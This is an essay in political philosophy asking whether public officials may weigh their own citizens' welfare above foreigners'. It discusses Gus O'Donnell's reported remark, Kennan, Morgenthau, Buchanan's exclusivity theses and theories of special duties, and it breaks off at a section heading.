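# Whether Public Officials May Put Their Own Citizens Before Foreigners

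## The question and the distinctions it needs

Public officials work for one political community, but their decisions about immigration, trade, aid, war and pollution also affect people outside it. Moral and political philosophers disagree about how much those outsiders should count. Some hold that an official should attend only to the national interest. Others hold that a benefit to a foreigner matters exactly as much as the same benefit to a citizen, and that officials should act on this. Still others allow some preference for citizens but disagree about its source and limits. Philosophers call such a preference compatriot partiality. Cosmopolitanism is the view that every human being is an equal object of moral concern, whatever their citizenship. Someone can hold this view and still conclude that officials should mostly look after their own citizens.

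### A civil servant's view of his job

Officials rarely discuss the matter in these terms, at least in public. Gus O'Donnell, then Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, did so in private at an Oxford college dinner in spring 2011. He was sitting next to David Goodhart, the founding editor of *Prospect*, who mentioned that he was writing a book about immigration. According to Goodhart's *The Road to Somewhere* (2017), O'Donnell replied that at the Treasury he had pressed for as open a door as possible, and added, "I think it's my job to maximise global welfare not national welfare." Goodhart then asked Mark Thompson, then Director-General of the BBC, which should come first if the two conflicted, and Thompson also chose global welfare.

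The wording varies between tellings in ways that change the meaning. Goodhart first published the story in 2013 without the names. In the *Daily Mail* version, the official says "I saw it as my job", and a "because" in square brackets ties the remark to his advice at the Treasury. *A response from David Goodhart* (Goodhart 2013) explains that newspapers rewrite and simplify excerpts, and gives the text of an article he wrote himself for the *Sunday Times*. There the official says "I think it's my job", in the present tense, and an ellipsis separates this from the sentence about the Treasury. The *Mail* version therefore makes global welfare the reason for a past policy argument, while Goodhart's own text has only a general statement by a man then running the civil service. In the 2013 tellings, the television executive also says that he owed more to someone in Burundi than to someone in Birmingham,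 a line missing from the 2017 book. Goodhart writes that O'Donnell later confirmed his recollection, but Goodhart is also the source for that confirmation.

Jonathan Portes, an economist who had worked on migration policy inside government, replied to the newspaper versions in *David Goodhart’s British fantasy*, published by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. He asked what policy would have looked like if the Treasury had cared as much about Burundi as about Birmingham. Burundians would presumably have been free to move to Britain, and aid to Burundi would have matched, per head, what the state spent on people in Birmingham. In fact, when Britain had an aid programme in Burundi, it came to about £2 a head per year, against very roughly £10,000 a head for public services in Birmingham. Under two governments, the Treasury had also done its best to stop the target of spending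 0.7% of national income on aid from becoming law. Portes wrote that the Treasury's real aim in immigration policy was the economic welfare of the United Kingdom, usually measured by GDP, and that nobody in any department argued against treating British interests as paramount.

Portes was lead author on the 2001 Cabinet Office paper behind much of this policy, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in the dispute. His case about what British policy was is much stronger than Goodhart's. Goodhart replied that he had never said otherwise and had only reported the beliefs of two influential people, whom he had called unusual. Portes's figures cannot show what O'Donnell believed or whether that belief influenced his advice, since ministers may adopt a policy for different reasons from the official who recommended it. According to Nuffield College, O'Donnell became Permanent Secretary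 of the Treasury in 2002, so he was its top official when the government opened the labour market to the EU's new eastern members in 2004. Goodhart describes him as a powerful advocate of openness.

O'Donnell seems to have seen little conflict. Goodhart reports his view that immigration, apart from some short-term losers, also serves the average British person. The Independent reported that after he retired he attacked the coalition government's cap on migration as a "big barrier to growth" because it shut out skilled workers who would benefit Britain's economy. Where the same policy best serves both global and national welfare, an official who cares about the whole world and one who cares only about Britain will give the same advice, so nobody needs to ask which of them is right. The story has lasted because people suspect that global and national welfare sometimes conflict. *Rachel Reeves’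 immigration balancing act* (Eaton 2026) used it as recently as January 2026 to show how sharply the Treasury had broken with its own traditions on immigration.

### Three questions that the story runs together

Much of the argument over O'Donnell's remark mixes up what a private person owes foreigners, what a state owes them, and what a state employee may do about it.

The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries can prevent deaths elsewhere by giving away part of their income, and that distance and nationality do not weaken the reason to do so. A civil servant who agrees can, as a private person, give away part of her salary. But it does not yet follow that she may use public money or shape public policy to the same end, because neither belongs to her.

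What the state owes foreigners is a separate question from whose welfare its officials should serve. Michael Howard, a former leader of the Conservative Party, called the dinner-table sentiments "deeply shocking" in *'The British Dream', by David Goodhart* (2013) and hoped that the civil servant was no longer in post. Yet as leader he had committed his party to the 0.7% aid target, partly from a sense of obligation to people abroad and partly because less poverty there might reduce the pressure to emigrate. Howard evidently thought that Britain owed foreigners something and also that a British civil servant should not take global welfare as his brief, and these two views are consistent.

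The employee's position is the subject of *Immigration* (2013), a blog post written in response to Goodhart's story. Its central claim is that the moral merits of serving mankind as a whole are beside the point. British taxpayers paid the man to further British interests, no British government had won an election on a promise to maximise global welfare, and so he was wrong about what his job was. The American diplomat George Kennan had applied a similar thought to whole governments, which he regarded as agents of their national societies, in Kennan (1985), in *Morality and Foreign Policy*|

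A civil servant is one step further removed from citizens, since citizens choose politicians and officials work for the politicians. In Britain, the Institute for Government's *Treasury orthodoxy* (2024) describes serving the chancellor as the Treasury's consistent first priority, ahead of its officials' own beliefs. So even if Britain owes a great deal to people abroad, an individual official may lack the authority to act on that obligation. And even if a state owes foreigners very little help, an official might still have to refuse an order to do something terrible to them.

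### Agents, trustees and duties

A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. A fiduciary holds power over another's affairs and must use it loyally for the other's benefit, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. Public office has long been seen as a fiduciary position. *Fiduciary Government*, by Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, traces this idea from Plato and Cicero through Locke to the American founders, and notes that different versions of it have different implications. On an agency model, the fiduciary should follow the principal's present instructions or preferences, while on a trustee model, the fiduciary has more room to judge what would be good for the beneficiaries.

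If officials are agents in the strict sense, the public's wish for less immigration counts heavily against an official like O'Donnell, whatever its economic effects. If they are more like trustees, he can answer that immigration is good for British people even when they dislike it. Under either model, he may not pursue global welfare for its own sake unless foreigners are among the people he serves, and calling him a fiduciary does not settle who those people are. Criddle and colleagues give the example of a state legislator, whose beneficiaries could be the citizens who voted for her, everyone in her state, everyone in her nation, or a public that includes noncitizens and future citizens.

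To call someone impartial, one also has to say towards which group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which a person is impartial in some respect towards some group if it makes no difference to her actions, in that respect, which members of the group gain or lose. A tax inspector who treats every British taxpayer alike is impartial among them, but she may still favour them over Kenyans. People expect more impartiality of judges and bureaucrats than of almost anyone else, but they usually mean impartiality among those under the officials' jurisdiction. Moral impartiality in the full sense means giving equal interests equal weight, whoever has them, and partiality means giving some people's interests extra weight because of who they are or how they are related to the person deciding.

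Impartiality in this sense does not require treating everybody the same. Jailing all accused persons for a year, guilty or not, would treat them the same but not as equals, because it would ignore what each deserves. A state that pays pensions to its own citizens and not to foreigners also has not necessarily judged that foreigners matter less, because that depends on its reason for the difference.

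Philosophers also distinguish general duties, which we owe to others merely because they are people, from special duties, which we owe to particular individuals (Goodin 1988, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*). Promises and family ties are standard sources of special duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* includes fellow citizens among the people to whom we commonly think we owe something extra.

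The question also requires distinguishing negative duties (not to harm people) from positive duties (to help them). A government that lets its factories poison a river flowing into the next country breaches a negative duty. If it declines to pay for clean water there, it may be accused of neglecting a positive duty. Many people would let officials put citizens first when giving help but not when causing harm.

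A constraint is a rule that forbids some ways of treating people, however large the benefit to others. The usual example is a case in which committing one murder would prevent five. Someone who accepts a constraint against murder would not commit the one, even though someone who cares only about the total outcome would weigh it against the five. Not every negative duty is a constraint, because one can think that harming foreigners is worse than failing to help them and still allow harming them when enough is at stake.

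### A formula for comparing the positions

With these terms in hand, a simple formula makes the positions easier to compare:

total value = citizens' gains + *w* × foreigners' gains, subject to constraints

The weight *w* is how much a benefit to a foreigner counts relative to the same benefit to a citizen, where 0 means not at all and 1 means equally. Losses count as negative benefits. Suppose a policy would bring citizens a gain of 100 and foreigners a loss of 400. The official should go ahead if *w* = 0, since the policy's value is then 100, but not if *w* = 1, since its value is then −300. The gain and the weighted loss are equal at *w* = 0.25, so an official can reject the policy without believing in full equality. And if the policy works by, say, poisoning that river, a constraint may rule it out even at *w* = 0.

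The gains are measured in welfare, not money. An extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so spending on much poorer foreigners can still be the better choice when *w* is low. If the money would produce 1 unit of benefit at home and 20 abroad, spending it abroad produces the greater weighted benefit whenever *w* is above 0.05.

The weight comes up in policy debates as well as in philosophy. After the quarrel over Burundi, Portes and the economic commentator Martin Wolf discussed it in NIESR's *The (economic) objectives of immigration policy*. Wolf said the government should give the welfare of future immigrants a weight of zero or close to zero. He thought the budget showed that the British public agreed, because about 95% of public spending went to 60 million residents and at most 5% to the other 7 billion people in the world. That is more than two thousand times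 as much per resident as per person elsewhere.

We cannot tell from spending figures alone whether a government has a low *w* or accepts a constraint on how officials may use other people's taxes. Residents pay most of the taxes, so a government that gave foreigners a fairly high weight but thought taxpayers had a right to the benefit of their own money might produce much the same budget. Portes's £2 and £10,000 have the same limitation, but they are enough for his purpose, which was to show that the Treasury did not in practice treat Burundi like Birmingham.

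Portes was willing to assume a weight of zero for the sake of argument, but asked when it becomes positive, and when it reaches 1, as immigrants settle and eventually become citizens. Wolf replied that countries, like clubs, decide who their members are, and that people matter to the club once they belong. He admitted that such lines are somewhat arbitrary. The formula can't be used to draw them, because applying it requires already knowing who is a citizen and who is a foreigner.

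Five positions dominate the debate. The first is that officials may serve only the national interest, so *w* is 0. Allen Buchanan's *In the national interest* (2009) calls the version that makes this a duty in all foreign policy the Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis. The second position is that fellow citizens have stronger but limited claims, so *w* is between 0 and 1, and constraints protect foreigners from serious harm. The third is that borders only divide up duties owed to everyone, so *w* is 1 for the world as a whole, but each state's officials apply the formula mainly to their own citizens because other states are supposed to look after theirs. The fourth, which Benvenisti defends in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2011), is that states are also trustees for people abroad, so *w* is above 0 and officials must take foreigners into account even where no treaty requires it. The fifth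 is that officials should count everyone's welfare equally, so *w* is 1 and each official applies the formula directly, with or without constraints.

The formula helps compare these positions, but some of them do not fit it well. If states are trustees for outsiders, they may owe them, among other things, a fair hearing before deciding, which is not a quantity of welfare. People who believe in special duties to compatriots often think that citizens have different kinds of claims, such as a claim to a vote, and not just heavier ones. The philosopher John Taurek denied that the goods of different people can be added into a meaningful total, so on his view the formula could not be applied even within a single country. Kennan would have objected for a different reason. He held that a nation's needs for security, political integrity and well-being have "no moral quality" and come simply with being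 a sovereign state, so a government that looks after them is not making a moral calculation, even one that gives foreigners a weight of zero.

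## The view that officials may serve only the national interest

George Kennan made the most careful case for putting the national interest first, and he attached conditions that blunter versions leave out. He headed policy planning at the State Department in the late 1940s, and in 1951 he published lectures complaining that American statesmen at the turn of the century had judged other governments too moralistically. Some readers concluded that he wanted an amoral or even immoral foreign policy. Kennan answered them in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985).

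### Kennan's argument

Governments conduct diplomacy, so Kennan asks how governments should behave. He argues that their obligations differ from those of individuals because "Government is an agent, not a principal." A government's primary obligation, in his view, is to its society's interests, not to the moral impulses that some members of that society may feel.

Those interests are the needs for security, political integrity and well-being, which he refuses to call good or bad. A philosopher may ask whether there ought to be an American state, but the American government can't, because by taking office it has already accepted that the state should be sovereign and that its people should be safe and reasonably prosperous. It needs no moral justification for acting on those assumptions and doesn't have to accept reproach for doing so.

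This is persuasive as a point about roles. A finance minister doesn't have to defend the country's existence before presenting a budget. But it justifies only the aim of serving the national interest, not every means of pursuing it. A parent who needs no excuse for wanting to feed her children may still need one for how she gets the food. Kennan's word "primary" also leaves room for secondary obligations.

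Kennan's agent is closer to what the previous section called a trustee, since it serves the society's interests rather than its wishes. If most Americans wanted their government to relieve a famine abroad, an agent in the strict sense would have a reason to do it. Kennan mentions only the moral impulses of "individual elements" of society, so it is unclear what he thinks a government should do when nearly everyone shares such an impulse.

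He adds that looking after Americans is so large a task that it will leave a government little energy for anything else. He also argues that governments have no internationally accepted moral code to appeal to. They readily sign documents such as the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war in 1928, or the human rights parts of the 1975 Helsinki accords, because the wording is too vague to bind them. A government that wants to act morally must therefore use its own country's standards, and it cannot assume that others share them.

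An essay in Public Discourse, written during the Biden administration, develops the point about limited energy by arguing that state resources are finite and are the common property of citizens. It quotes a Spanish minister who told Philip II in 1591 that if God had wanted him to remedy all the world's troubles, God would have given him the money and strength to do so. The essay also argues that when our house and our neighbour's are both on fire, we should point the hose at our own.

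Scarcity forces a government to choose whom to help, but an official who counted everyone equally would also have to choose, and might send the money abroad, where it often does more good. The example of the two fires works because the stakes are as high at home as next door. It gives much less support to a government that repaints its own house while the neighbour's burns. Common ownership of the state's resources is a better argument, but it bears on how a government spends money and hardly at all on whether the government may harm people abroad.

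Much of Kennan's article makes a narrower criticism, of American governments that tell other governments how to behave. He thought these campaigns were often based on poor knowledge of distant places and shaped by lobbies at home, while foreigners had to live with the results. They were also inconsistent, since Washington imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union over Afghanistan but had reacted very little to China's similar action in Tibet. These are good reasons to distrust a government that says it is acting for foreigners' benefit. An official who cared about foreigners as much as about Americans would find them just as strong, because she would not want to hurt foreigners through ignorance.

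### The limits Kennan sets

Kennan grants governments immunity from moral reproach only if they conceive of national security "reasonably, not extravagantly". No country can be completely secure in a nuclear age, and the security it does have depends on its rivals' intentions as well as their weapons. So a government loses this immunity if it treats its own security needs as legitimate but not those of other nations.

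He also wants moral restraint in a country's own conduct, where its government can be held responsible for the results. His main example is secret operations. After the Second World War he had favoured creating an American capacity for them, because Stalin's methods seemed dangerous to a weakened Western Europe. By 1985 he regretted this, because he thought such operations conflicted with American standards and damaged the openness on which American diplomacy relied. He allowed rare exceptions, including the capture of the men who had seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. He answered the objection that restraint would make the country less able to fight its enemies by saying it would have to live with that limitation.

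Kennan asked the United States to match its commitments to its means and to prioritize preventing two catastrophes, a major war between industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. Both would hurt Americans, so the national interest alone is enough reason to prevent them. But Kennan also has a moral reason, because he sees something like sacrilege in risking the planet for the comforts and rivalries of one generation.

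### Morgenthau on moral crusades

Late in 1948 Kennan invited Hans Morgenthau, the German-born theorist of international relations, to join the State Department's policy consultants. According to *Hans Morgenthau and the National Interest*, Morgenthau first used the concept of the national interest in an essay of spring 1949, as a corrective to legalism, moralism and sentimentality in American politics. Three years later he called it "the one guiding star" of foreign policy, a phrase Buchanan quotes in *In the national interest*. But in practice Morgenthau used the concept to argue for restraint, and by 1950 he openly supported a negotiated settlement with the Soviet Union.

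His reasons appear in a chapter of his textbook *Politics Among Nations*, which IR Folks from Times Past's *The Nine Rules of Diplomacy* (2011) reproduces at length. Europe's Wars of Religion, he wrote, had shown that trying to impose one's own faith on others is futile and costly. It took a century of slaughter for the two sides to learn to live together, and he feared that followers of the Cold War's rival political creeds would need the same lesson. He proposed defining the aims of foreign policy by the national interest, and the national interest by security, meaning the integrity of a nation's territory and institutions. A government that stops trying to impose its creed, he argued, can judge its own interests rationally. Once it feels secure in those interests, it can look at the world from its rival's point of view and compromise on whatever is not vital.

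Morgenthau applied the same thinking to Communist China. According to *Hans J Morgenthau six principles of political realism*, the new government plainly violated Western moral principles, but whether Western governments should deal with it depended on the interests and power on each side. Morgenthau still thought that international politics had moral limits. The Carnegie Council, introducing a lecture in his memory, quoted him calling it a "misconception" that world politics is so evil that looking for moral limits is pointless.

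Morgenthau's argument depends on the harm intolerance does to everyone, since religious and ideological wars kill foreigners as well as citizens. He also held that, in the nuclear age, diplomacy could make one nation safe only by making all nations safe. Someone who gave foreigners' interests the same weight as citizens' interests could accept both claims.

Kennan's definition of the national interest is also much narrower than what most people now mean by it. If the national interest means security, it is easy to see why it should usually come first, but many official decisions, including most of those about trade and visas, hardly affect security. If it means anything that makes citizens better off, as Kennan's "well-being" suggests, it covers nearly every decision, but many of the gains are too small to be as urgent. Defenders of an exclusive concern for the national interest need it to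 be both as urgent as security and at stake in nearly every decision.

### Citizens as shareholders

Steve Sailer, an American journalist, defends a version of this view that he calls citizenism, which he set out in *The American Conservative* in 2006. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted his definition on Econlib (2012): Americans should be "biased in favor of" people who are already citizens, and put their welfare ahead of foreigners'. The website Open Borders, which favours freer migration and so opposes the view, says that citizenism applies to citizens when they vote as well as to governments, and that it calls for loyalty to fellow citizens without any belief that they are better than other people. The site admits that few people use the label, but argues in *Is citizenism a commonly held belief system* that most arguments for restricting immigration give citizens' welfare the same priority.

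Sailer explains the idea with a story from business school. His professor asked whether a company's managers could sell new shares for less than they were worth. Sailer said yes, because the buyers would gain what the existing shareholders lost. The professor said he was wrong because managers have an obligation to current shareholders and none to people who might buy shares later.

Suppose a company is worth £1,000 and has 100 shares worth £10 each. It sells another 100 at £5. The company is now worth £1,500, and each of its 200 shares is worth £7.50. The old shareholders have together lost £250, which the new ones have gained. Sailer was right about the total but wrong about the managers' duty. He thinks the same logic applies to American citizenship, which a government should not grant for less than it is worth.

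The arithmetic of selling shares does not apply to immigration. When a company sells shares below their value, the buyers gain exactly what the existing shareholders lose. An immigrant may gain far more than citizens lose, and citizens may gain too, as Gus O'Donnell believed. The analogy is about whose gains a manager should count, and on that question it is stricter than Sailer's own definition, because the professor gave future shareholders no weight at all. Under Sailer's definition, an official can be biased towards citizens and still give foreigners half as much weight.

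Caplan asked whether managers may poison a competitor's products to make their shareholders richer. They obviously may not, so basic moral obligations come before duties to shareholders. Caplan wanted citizenists to say which obligations they recognised towards foreigners. Sailer replied in the comments that he was, of course, against enriching Americans by invading Canada and enslaving Canadians. In a second Econlib post, Caplan welcomed the reply and asked for examples of policies that were only just acceptable and policies that were only just unacceptable.

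The request was fair, because the two men disagree about whether turning a foreigner away at the border harms him or merely declines to help him. Caplan believes that a government wrongs a foreigner when it stops him from taking a job that a willing employer has offered him. Sailer compares the country to a family home, where a teenager has no right to move a stranger in. Caplan answers that the comparison works only if the government really owns the house he calls his own. So both men could accept a ban on harming foreigners and still disagree about immigration control.

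### Two exclusivity theses

In a chapter that first appeared in a 2005 collection on cosmopolitanism, Buchanan states these ideas precisely enough to test. His Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis reads: "A state's foreign policy always ought to be determined exclusively by the national interest." He understands foreign policy broadly, to include war and peace, international law, trade, finance and aid. He takes the thesis to allow other considerations to guide decisions that don't affect the national interest, since otherwise it would be too easy to dismiss.

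Hunt (2014), in *The Global Ethics of Helping and Harming*, quotes the weaker Permissible Exclusivity Thesis. It holds that it is "always permissible" for a state to base its foreign policy on the national interest alone, and that a state may "in any case" put that interest above "all other values". The thesis allows a government to be generous to foreigners but does not require it.

Buchanan concentrates on the weaker thesis, that a government is always permitted to follow the national interest alone. Nobody can have a duty to do what is forbidden, so one case in which a government may not follow the national interest alone refutes both this permissible thesis and the obligatory one, that it always ought to. Refuting the obligatory thesis does not refute the permissible one, since someone who thinks generosity to foreigners is optional can reject the first and keep the second.

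The permissible thesis is weaker, but it is still a strong claim. Because it includes the words "always" and "in any case", it allows a government to give foreigners no weight whenever it chooses, with no constraints on how it treats them. Brock and Brighouse, in the *Introduction* to the collection, point out that nobody can combine this with a belief in human rights, which must sometimes override the national interest if they are to count for anything. The thesis even contradicts what they call weak cosmopolitanism, the view that we have some obligations beyond our borders and that these have some moral weight. They suggest that people accept the permissible thesis because they think the only alternative is to give the national interest no special weight.

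A single aggressive war against a harmless country would be a counterexample to the thesis. A defender of the thesis therefore has to explain why ordinary moral judgments about such cases don't apply to states. Buchanan examines two attempts to do so.

### Fiduciary realism and the state of nature

The first of these defences, which Buchanan calls fiduciary realism, holds that leaders are fiduciaries whose overriding duty is to maximise the national interest. This claim is not enough by itself, because people who become guardians or doctors keep the obligations they already had to everyone else. The defence therefore also needs a reason to think that leaders have no such obligations to foreigners, which it seeks in a view of what the world is like.

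It finds one in Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who argued that people without a government would live in constant fear of each other and could not safely keep moral rules. Christopher Parsons' *Review of “In the national interest” by Allen Buchanan* lists what a realist must assume in order to treat states in the same way:

- No global sovereign can enforce rules of peaceful cooperation.
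- States are roughly equal in power.
- States care above all about their own survival.
- It is therefore rational for each state to try to dominate the others before they dominate it.
- Moral rules do not apply in such conditions.

Although no world government exists, states keep many agreements because they want other states to keep them too. They also trade, share technology and run cultural exchanges. Hobbes's argument works only if cooperation is too dangerous to try, and the absence of a sovereign does not by itself make it so.

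The assumption that countries have equal power is false. Equality matters in Hobbes's argument because nobody is safe when even the weakest person can kill the strongest while he sleeps. Burundi cannot threaten the United States in that way. Nuclear weapons make the countries that own them vulnerable to each other, whatever their size, but few countries own them. Kennan and Morgenthau also concluded from that vulnerability that a nation has to take its rivals' security seriously.

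Some states do face threats to their survival. Iraq occupied Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991, and Ukraine was fighting for its existence in 2022. A government in that position has a strong case for thinking about little else. But most governments do not face such a threat most of the time, and even a threatened government makes many decisions that have no bearing on the threat. Buchanan's own example is a country that is already exceptionally rich and well protected. The exclusive view allows its government to put making the country slightly richer ahead of greatly improving the lives of the worst-off people in the world, and fear of conquest cannot justify that choice.

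A realist can answer that security is never guaranteed. Friendly neighbours may turn hostile and wealth can be converted into weapons, so any gain today may help a country survive later. This is a good reason to keep an army and some reserves. But one more slightly favourable tariff adds very little to a country's chance of survival, and helping foreigners may also make a country safer, for instance by strengthening an ally. Once a government has to compare small changes in risk, it is weighing survival against other things, and these can include the interests of foreigners.

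The danger states face also doesn't imply that they should try to dominate others, since a state that tries may frighten its neighbours into an alliance against it. Less extreme realists do not recommend domination. *In Defense of Realism* describes realism as a general disposition toward politics. On this view, conflict never ends, though particular arrangements can reduce it, and political communities easily brush aside moral appeals when it suits them. This is a prediction about how states behave, and someone could accept it while condemning much of that behaviour.

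The remaining claim is that moral rules do not apply. Hobbes's reason is that a person who keeps the rules while others break them will be ruined. Where that danger exists, it may excuse breaking a rule. But a government can often keep a rule at little or no risk, for example by not dumping toxic waste on a weak neighbour or by sending blankets after an earthquake, and then it has no such excuse. John Locke, writing a generation later, held that people without a common government still have moral duties, and Hunt applies this to states.

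Parsons reports that Buchanan offers examples that count against the Hobbesian picture and leaves realists to justify it, without trying to refute it outright. That is enough here, because the permissible thesis covers all states and all decisions. Its defenders need the picture to be accurate for all of them, but it fits only a few states some of the time.

### The instrumental defence

Buchanan's other opponents concede that foreigners have human rights and that the national interest is not the highest value. But they argue that humanity will do best if each state pursues its own interest, much as buyers and sellers in a market can benefit everyone by looking after themselves.

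Markets work badly when people can harm others without compensating them, and the same is true of states. Suppose two countries can each adopt the policy from the previous section, which brings a country's own citizens a gain of 100 and foreigners a loss of 400. If both governments count only their own citizens, both go ahead, and the people of each country end up with 100 − 400 = −300. Two sensible governments would notice this and sign a treaty out of self-interest. But when only one country can harm the other, as when it lies upstream on a shared river, its government has no selfish reason to sign one unless the other can pay it or retaliate.

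Morgenthau's warning about crusades is a better basis for the instrumental defence. According to Parsons's summary, Buchanan finds two unstated premises in it: that different societies have incompatible moralities, and that a state guided by its morality will try to force it on others. Buchanan answers that moral systems overlap a good deal, particularly in the aim of peaceful coexistence, and that a global culture of basic human rights now exists. A legal system based on those rights would restrain a crusading power because it would forbid aggressive war.

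Hunt is not entirely convinced. Buchanan elsewhere counts democratic government as a basic human right, but Hunt doubts that this view is widely shared. If rich states had a duty to promote democracy abroad, they might have to intervene very often, and Hunt takes recent wars and attempts at nation-building as some support for Morgenthau's fear. Morgenthau's argument is strong here, because a government that has decided to improve another country by force is likely to know too little about that country and to think too well of itself.

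The argument loses its strength when a state forces nothing on anyone, since refusing to poison a river or sending food to people who have asked for it is not a crusade. Unnecessary wars can also start without a crusade. In Morgenthau's own account of the Crimean War, Britain and France had almost settled the quarrel between Russia and Turkey when Turkey, counting on their support, provoked a war that British and French interests did not require.

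If exclusivity is justified by its benefits to humanity, that justification does not cover cases where following the national interest would clearly make the world worse off. The exception is if officials are so bad at recognising these cases that they would do less harm by never looking for them. This is plausible for regime change, where governments have often been wrong, but much less so for disaster relief, where an official can see that people need water and tents.

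### What Kennan actually held

Kennan held neither exclusivity thesis. He concluded that the national interest, reasonably conceived, is the legitimate motive for "a large portion of the nation's behavior". If he had meant all of it, he would have had no reason to say that a government with an extravagant idea of its own security deserves moral reproach, or to accept limits on secret operations even when those limits might disadvantage the country. He wanted the United States to mind its own business unless it had some "overwhelming reason" to do otherwise, and a state that may put its own interest first "in any case" needs no such exception. His demand that governments recognise other nations' security needs as legitimate is plainly moral, although a sceptic could call his limits prudent advice, since he thought that restraint made American diplomacy stronger.

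His position is close to one that Hunt thinks can survive Buchanan's criticism, which is that a state may pursue only the national interest as long as it respects its negative duties. Hunt argues that nobody has found a principled limit to positive duties. If a rich state must rescue people after a tsunami, it seems that it must also help the many more who die each year of preventable causes, and it is then hard to say where its duty ends.

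Buchanan also rejects the permissible thesis in his book *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*. He borrows a limit from the philosopher Liam Murphy, that nobody has to give more than they would if everyone did their share. But Buchanan adds exceptions, including one for when giving more than one's share would prevent a great injustice without requiring an excessive sacrifice. Hunt objects that there will always be suffering of this kind to prevent, so the limit no longer has any effect. Buchanan admits that he has no principled account of when a sacrifice is excessive.

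Hunt is right that the line is missing, but we can be sure that some cases fall on one side of a line without knowing exactly where it runs. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed well over 200,000 people, and by the middle of January governments had donated more than $3.5 billion, or about $3.50 for each of the roughly one billion people then living in rich countries. If states have only negative duties to foreigners, all those governments could have given nothing without doing wrong, provided that their own countries had nothing to gain from giving. Even the essay in Public Discourse, which says that foreign policy is not charity, accepts that a famine or a genocide is a grave injustice that ought to be addressed where feasible.

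## The view that fellow citizens have stronger but limited claims

Most people who think that rich governments had a duty to send help after the 2004 tsunami also think that those governments were allowed to spend far more on their own citizens. Anyone who believes both gives foreigners' interests some weight, but less than citizens' interests, and usually accepts constraints against seriously harming foreigners. This position is close to common sense, but if a Swede and an Indonesian matter equally, its defenders have to explain why the Swedish government may do more for the Swede even when the Indonesian is in greater need.

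### Equal worth and unequal reasons

Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, answers that how someone should treat a person depends on the relationship between them as well as on that person's worth. A father has a reason to pay for his daughter's piano lessons that the neighbours don't have, and the neighbours have the same kind of reason to pay for their own children's. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they belong to particular agents. None of these parents has to believe that their own child is objectively more important than the others.

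The weight *w* can express this if each government has its own. Suppose the British and Kenyan governments both give foreigners a weight of 0.5. The British government then counts a Kenyan half as much as a Briton, and the Kenyan government does the reverse. Both can be right if the weights measure the reasons each government has, whereas they would contradict each other if the weights measured what people are worth.

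The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that such reasons come from relationships we have good reason to value. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008) reconstruct his argument step by step in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* Scheffler holds that valuing a relationship for its own sake means, in part, seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person. A man who felt no more reason to visit his friend in hospital than to visit any other patient would not really value the friendship. So if we have good reason to value our relationships, we also have good reason to accept special responsibilities. Scheffler therefore rejects a dilemma he finds in Martha Nussbaum's work, that either looking after the people close to us is an efficient way of helping humanity or we must think those people are worth more than others. Goodin's theory that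 special duties merely share out general ones takes the first option.

Scheffler also states what he calls the distributive objection, which Seglow (2010) explains in *Associative Duties and Global Justice* with three people, A, B and C. A and B form a relationship and start to put each other first, which leaves C worse off even though C has done nothing. Suppose each person has 12 hours a month for helping the other two and at first divides them equally, so that everyone receives 12. Then A and B become friends, and each gives the other 9 hours and C only 3. If C goes on as before, A and B receive 15 hours each and C receives 6. If A and B are Sweden and Norway and C is Niger, the loss falls on people who were already much worse off.

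Scheffler accepts that this objection has force and wants a compromise between equality and loyalty. Abizadeh and Gilabert argue instead that a relationship creates special responsibilities only if it meets certain moral conditions. An abusive marriage doesn't create them, even if the wife believes it does, and a relationship that wrongs outsiders may not either. Seglow thinks that duties to fellow citizens are real, but that duties of global justice will probably outweigh them for some time because the world is so unequal. On all three accounts, C keeps a claim on A and B. How much weaker that claim may be depends on what sort of relationship A and B have, so defenders of compatriot partiality need to explain what sort of relationship fellow citizens have.

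### Between family and race

McMahan places nationality on a spectrum between family and race. Nearly everyone accepts partiality within the family and thinks that parents who showed none would be failing their children. Most people condemn racial partiality, except when the members of a persecuted group support each other. Nationality inspires loyalty and self-sacrifice, but only on behalf of insiders. Nationalists compare the nation to a family and their critics compare nationalism to racism, but McMahan thinks neither comparison is close.

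People's feelings cannot settle whether they owe more to their fellow citizens. McMahan describes experiments in which psychologists told people that they belonged to a group who consistently overestimated the number of dots flashed on a screen. Being told this made them favour their fellow overestimators and feel less kindly towards underestimators, even when the psychologists had made it up, though nobody thinks that overestimators have special duties to each other.

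One common defence of partiality appeals to feelings. The argument is that each of us sees the world from a personal point of view, so morality should let us give extra weight to what matters to us. McMahan objects that this would also permit a racist to favour the people he happens to care about. The defence also struggles to explain duties, since a mother who has stopped caring about her son must still feed him. Broadening the personal point of view to include a person's real interests may not help, because a parent doesn't look after a child mainly for her own benefit. McMahan concludes that the reasons for partiality come from the relationship itself, and that outsiders can recognise these reasons too.

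Given that conclusion, it matters how families and nations differ as relationships. Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, find two crucial differences. The first is that children start life helpless and benefit from having particular adults responsible for them, and the adults benefit from the role too. Parents are in this sense fiduciaries, and they could not do the job without being partial. Fellow nationals have no relationship so fundamental, unless people need nations for basic order and security, which Brighouse and Swift doubt. The second difference is that parents and children love one another when things go well, while most fellow nationals have never met.

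Seglow argues that fellow citizens can have special duties to each other even though most of them are strangers, because people belong to many valuable groups in which they know only some of the members, such as universities and trade unions. Citizens pay for each other's hospitals, sit on juries and argue about laws, and it would be arbitrary to say that a group of ten thousand can have special duties but a group of ten million can't. This seems right, but it shows only that citizens could have some special duties to each other, and these might be limited, as most people's duties to their trade union are.

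### Shared nationality

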